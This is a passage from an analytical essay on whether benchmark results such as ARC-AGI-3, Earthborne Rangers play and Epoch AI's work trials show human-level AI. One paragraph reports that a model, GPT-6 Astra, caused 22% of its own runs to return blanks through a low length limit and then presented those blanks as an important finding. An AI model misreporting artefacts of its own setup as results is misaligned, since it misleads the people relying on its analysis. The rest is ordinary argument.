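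The objection that a system could pass by looking up stored answers in a table is hard to answer conceptually, but it is less convincing as an explanation of today's models because somebody has to fill in the table. An ARC-AGI-3 screen has 4,096 cells in 16 possible colours, so there are 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible screens, a number with more than 4,900 digits. Hidden games are a reasonable way to rule out stored answers, but they don't rule out every unintelligent method.

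Maudlin's point about background knowledge is more useful for easy puzzles. Such knowledge lets us infer one human ability from another, which we can't safely do with a model. So holding people and models to the same standard doesn't mean treating the same score as equally good evidence for both.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that human minds and language models aren't comparable black boxes, because engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting tokens. In Vannacci's view, this mechanism explains what the models do without any appeal to intelligence, so establishing AGI would require behaviour that the mechanism can't fully account for.

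No computer program could meet this standard, because its mechanism accounts for everything it does. The standard would also mean, strangely, that human behaviour would stop being evidence of intelligence if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. Knowing how a system works at one level doesn't show that a description at another level is wrong.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus focus on generality in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills and that companies train for them. They cite psychology experiments in which pigeons learned to sort photographs by whether they showed people, including photographs the pigeons hadn't seen before. The pigeons had learned something real, but it wouldn't have helped them with a different kind of problem.

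Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that models struggle with long tasks and mostly recombine known techniques in mathematics, but that was before models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Their general objection holds up better. A model that does very well on the games but poorly on Humanity's Sixth Sense is an example of success that doesn't carry over to other tasks.

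Other critics question the terms of the debate. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, a theory that identifies a mind by what it does. Someone who rejects functionalism won't accept any benchmark result as proof. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects mainly to the question itself, but also to the essay's slip from "general intelligence" to AGI. If human-level intelligence is a loose collection of abilities, a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which of them a model has.

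### A receipt in April and a pass in September

ARC-AGI-3 offers an unusually clear test of how people reason from such results, because ARC Prize commented on both a failure and a pass. In April 2026, it released its records of human play and wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It argued that a system that learns like a person should manage games that untrained people can work out, and that the best models could hardly finish a level.

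The human records show that the games can be solved, but a claim that models fall short of humans also needs evidence that the models failed under fair conditions. In July, the official harness was found to have been deleting GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. Better memory settings removed less than a third of Sol's shortfall, so the conclusion was probably right, but the evidence for it was weaker than claimed.

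By September, Astra, run with its provider's memory settings, had used fewer moves than the human reference on 96% of levels. ARC Prize acknowledged that this contradicted its expectation that models would keep needing more moves than people, even in games they could solve. It called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals and are much simpler than the real world.

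It is consistent to treat failure on the test as proof that AGI has not arrived without treating a pass as proof that it has, since passing can be necessary without being sufficient. A driver must be able to read a road sign at 20 metres, for example, but also needs other skills. Not accepting a pass as proof can easily look like moving the goalposts, but ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch that saturation would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

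Failing the test can be stronger evidence against a model being a general learner than passing is for it, as a calculation with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being a general learner. A general learner would pass the test 95% of the time, and any other model would pass 20% of the time, perhaps through skills that only suit games. The chance that the model is a general learner then falls to 0.7% after a failure and rises to 35% after a pass. If the harness is so bad that even a general learner would fail half the time, a failure lowers the chance only to 6.5%.

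The example also shows that ARC Prize can't consistently treat a failure as strong evidence and a pass as no evidence, because if a failure would lower our confidence, a pass has to raise it. ARC Prize seems to accept this, since it calls Astra a step change.

The charge of moving goalposts is stronger in two other respects. First, ARC Prize's specific prediction about what separates people from AI failed within six months of the launch. That is a good reason to be cautious about the next distinction ARC Prize proposes.

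For future benchmarks, ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself. Most people would find such tasks very hard. A benchmark of innovation may be useful, but a model's failure on it wouldn't be part of the gap ARC Prize described in 2025, which consisted of tasks that are easy for people.

Both sides of the debate complain about shifting definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI a "constantly moving goalpost" because the criteria change whenever AI masters a task. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain of the opposite, that others have weakened the definition until current models meet it. Both complaints can be true of different people. Researchers can avoid this problem by stating before a test what a pass and a failure would each show. ARC Prize did this for a pass.

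### People fail too

When AI fails embarrassingly, its defenders often reply that people fail too. This is true of ARC-AGI-3, where only 42% of human attempts at the public games succeeded. A standard of 100% would clearly exclude most people, since anyone who finishes all 25 games must finish the hardest, BP35, and only two of 14 players did. If success in one game were unrelated to success in another, only about one person in five billion would finish the whole set. The real share is much higher because good players do well in many games.

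It follows that failing some of these games doesn't show a lack of general intelligence. Otherwise, most of the testers would lack it too.

People failed some games but finished others, while the models of March 2026 failed nearly all of them. Each tester attempted about nine games, and someone with a 42% chance of finishing each would have less than a 1% chance of finishing none. People and models should be compared across all the games they attempted, and by that measure the average tester did far better than any model at that time.

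ARC Prize's defenders can argue that the 42% understates people's ability, because more testers would have succeeded with more time and a better reason to persist. That is fair, but a model's failure should then also count for less if its harness discarded its notes.

People as a group are a poor standard for a single model, which weakens a different reply, that together they can solve every game. Applied consistently, this standard would also require one model to perform surgery, translate Sumerian and prove famous theorems, and few critics would wait for all of that before calling it human-level.

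A single model is most fairly compared with an individual, such as the median tester. By that standard, the best models were far below human level on these games in March and above it by September. The argument that people fail too is very weak for the questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense, because people got 93% of them right.

### Getting better with practice

People who fail a game can also improve by playing it again, which a single run can't measure. Epoch AI uses the board game Earthborne Rangers to test whether models can do this. A model plays eight practice games and then two that count, and its main score is the better of the two.

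Earlier models practised badly. Players choose a deck of cards, and Epoch AI groups the decks into 32 basic types. Each model used one type in at least half of its exploratory games, and some never tried another. The models had trouble even when given a strategy guide.

Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have averaged above the human median and occasionally matched the best human players. This is evidence against the claim that language models generally can't do well in a long, unfamiliar game. But improvement from the first game to the last matters more than the final score for the learning claim, because a model that played well from the start would score just as high without learning from practice.

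### From puzzles to work

Puzzles are quick to mark, but many people who ask about human-level AI want to know whether it can do a person's job. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) compared an older model, ChatGPT Codex 5.2, with PhD-level statisticians. The study reused a 2016 competition in which nine teams had each written a program to estimate a treatment's effect in 7,700 datasets. The model got the same instructions and wrote 20 programs.

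Three of the programs didn't run. Eight did about as well as the middle of the original field, and none matched the best teams. Two produced typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, where an effect of 0.8 counts as large. A statistician looking at the output would have rejected those two immediately. The average error over the 17 programs that ran is about 19 billion standard deviations, although 12 of them made no extreme errors. An average can therefore make a model look hopeless because of two programs, while a count of acceptable answers would hide how large their errors were.

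Epoch AI ran a broader test based on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round in October, in which six models did 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. On average, their work met 65% of the requirements Epoch would use to judge an employee, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece.

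A piece of work is good enough only if it meets every requirement, and some requirements are harder than others, so meeting 65% of them doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to doing the job. Models were good at suggesting research directions but worse at turning them into workable experiments.

Astra made one mistake that resembles the failures on easy puzzles. In a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these blanks as an important finding about the models it was testing. The analysis may have been competent, but Astra missed the simple fact that its own limit had caused the blanks, so the finding was meaningless.

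Tests of newer models led to the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two in its title, which lead Epoch's index of general AI capability. None met the standard for employees.

The trial is good evidence against the idea that a model that tops the benchmarks can simply take over a skilled job. It is weaker evidence about human-level intelligence in general, because most adults couldn't meet Epoch's standard either. The comparison is with people Epoch hired for this work, who know its style and habits. A new employee's first drafts would probably need revision too, so the trial would be more informative if new employees did the same tasks under the same rules.

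The choice of tasks also affects the result. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This is sensible for a test of what remains to be automated, but the score then leaves out work that models have already taken over. If Epoch keeps removing such tasks, the models could do a growing share of its work while their average stays at 65%.
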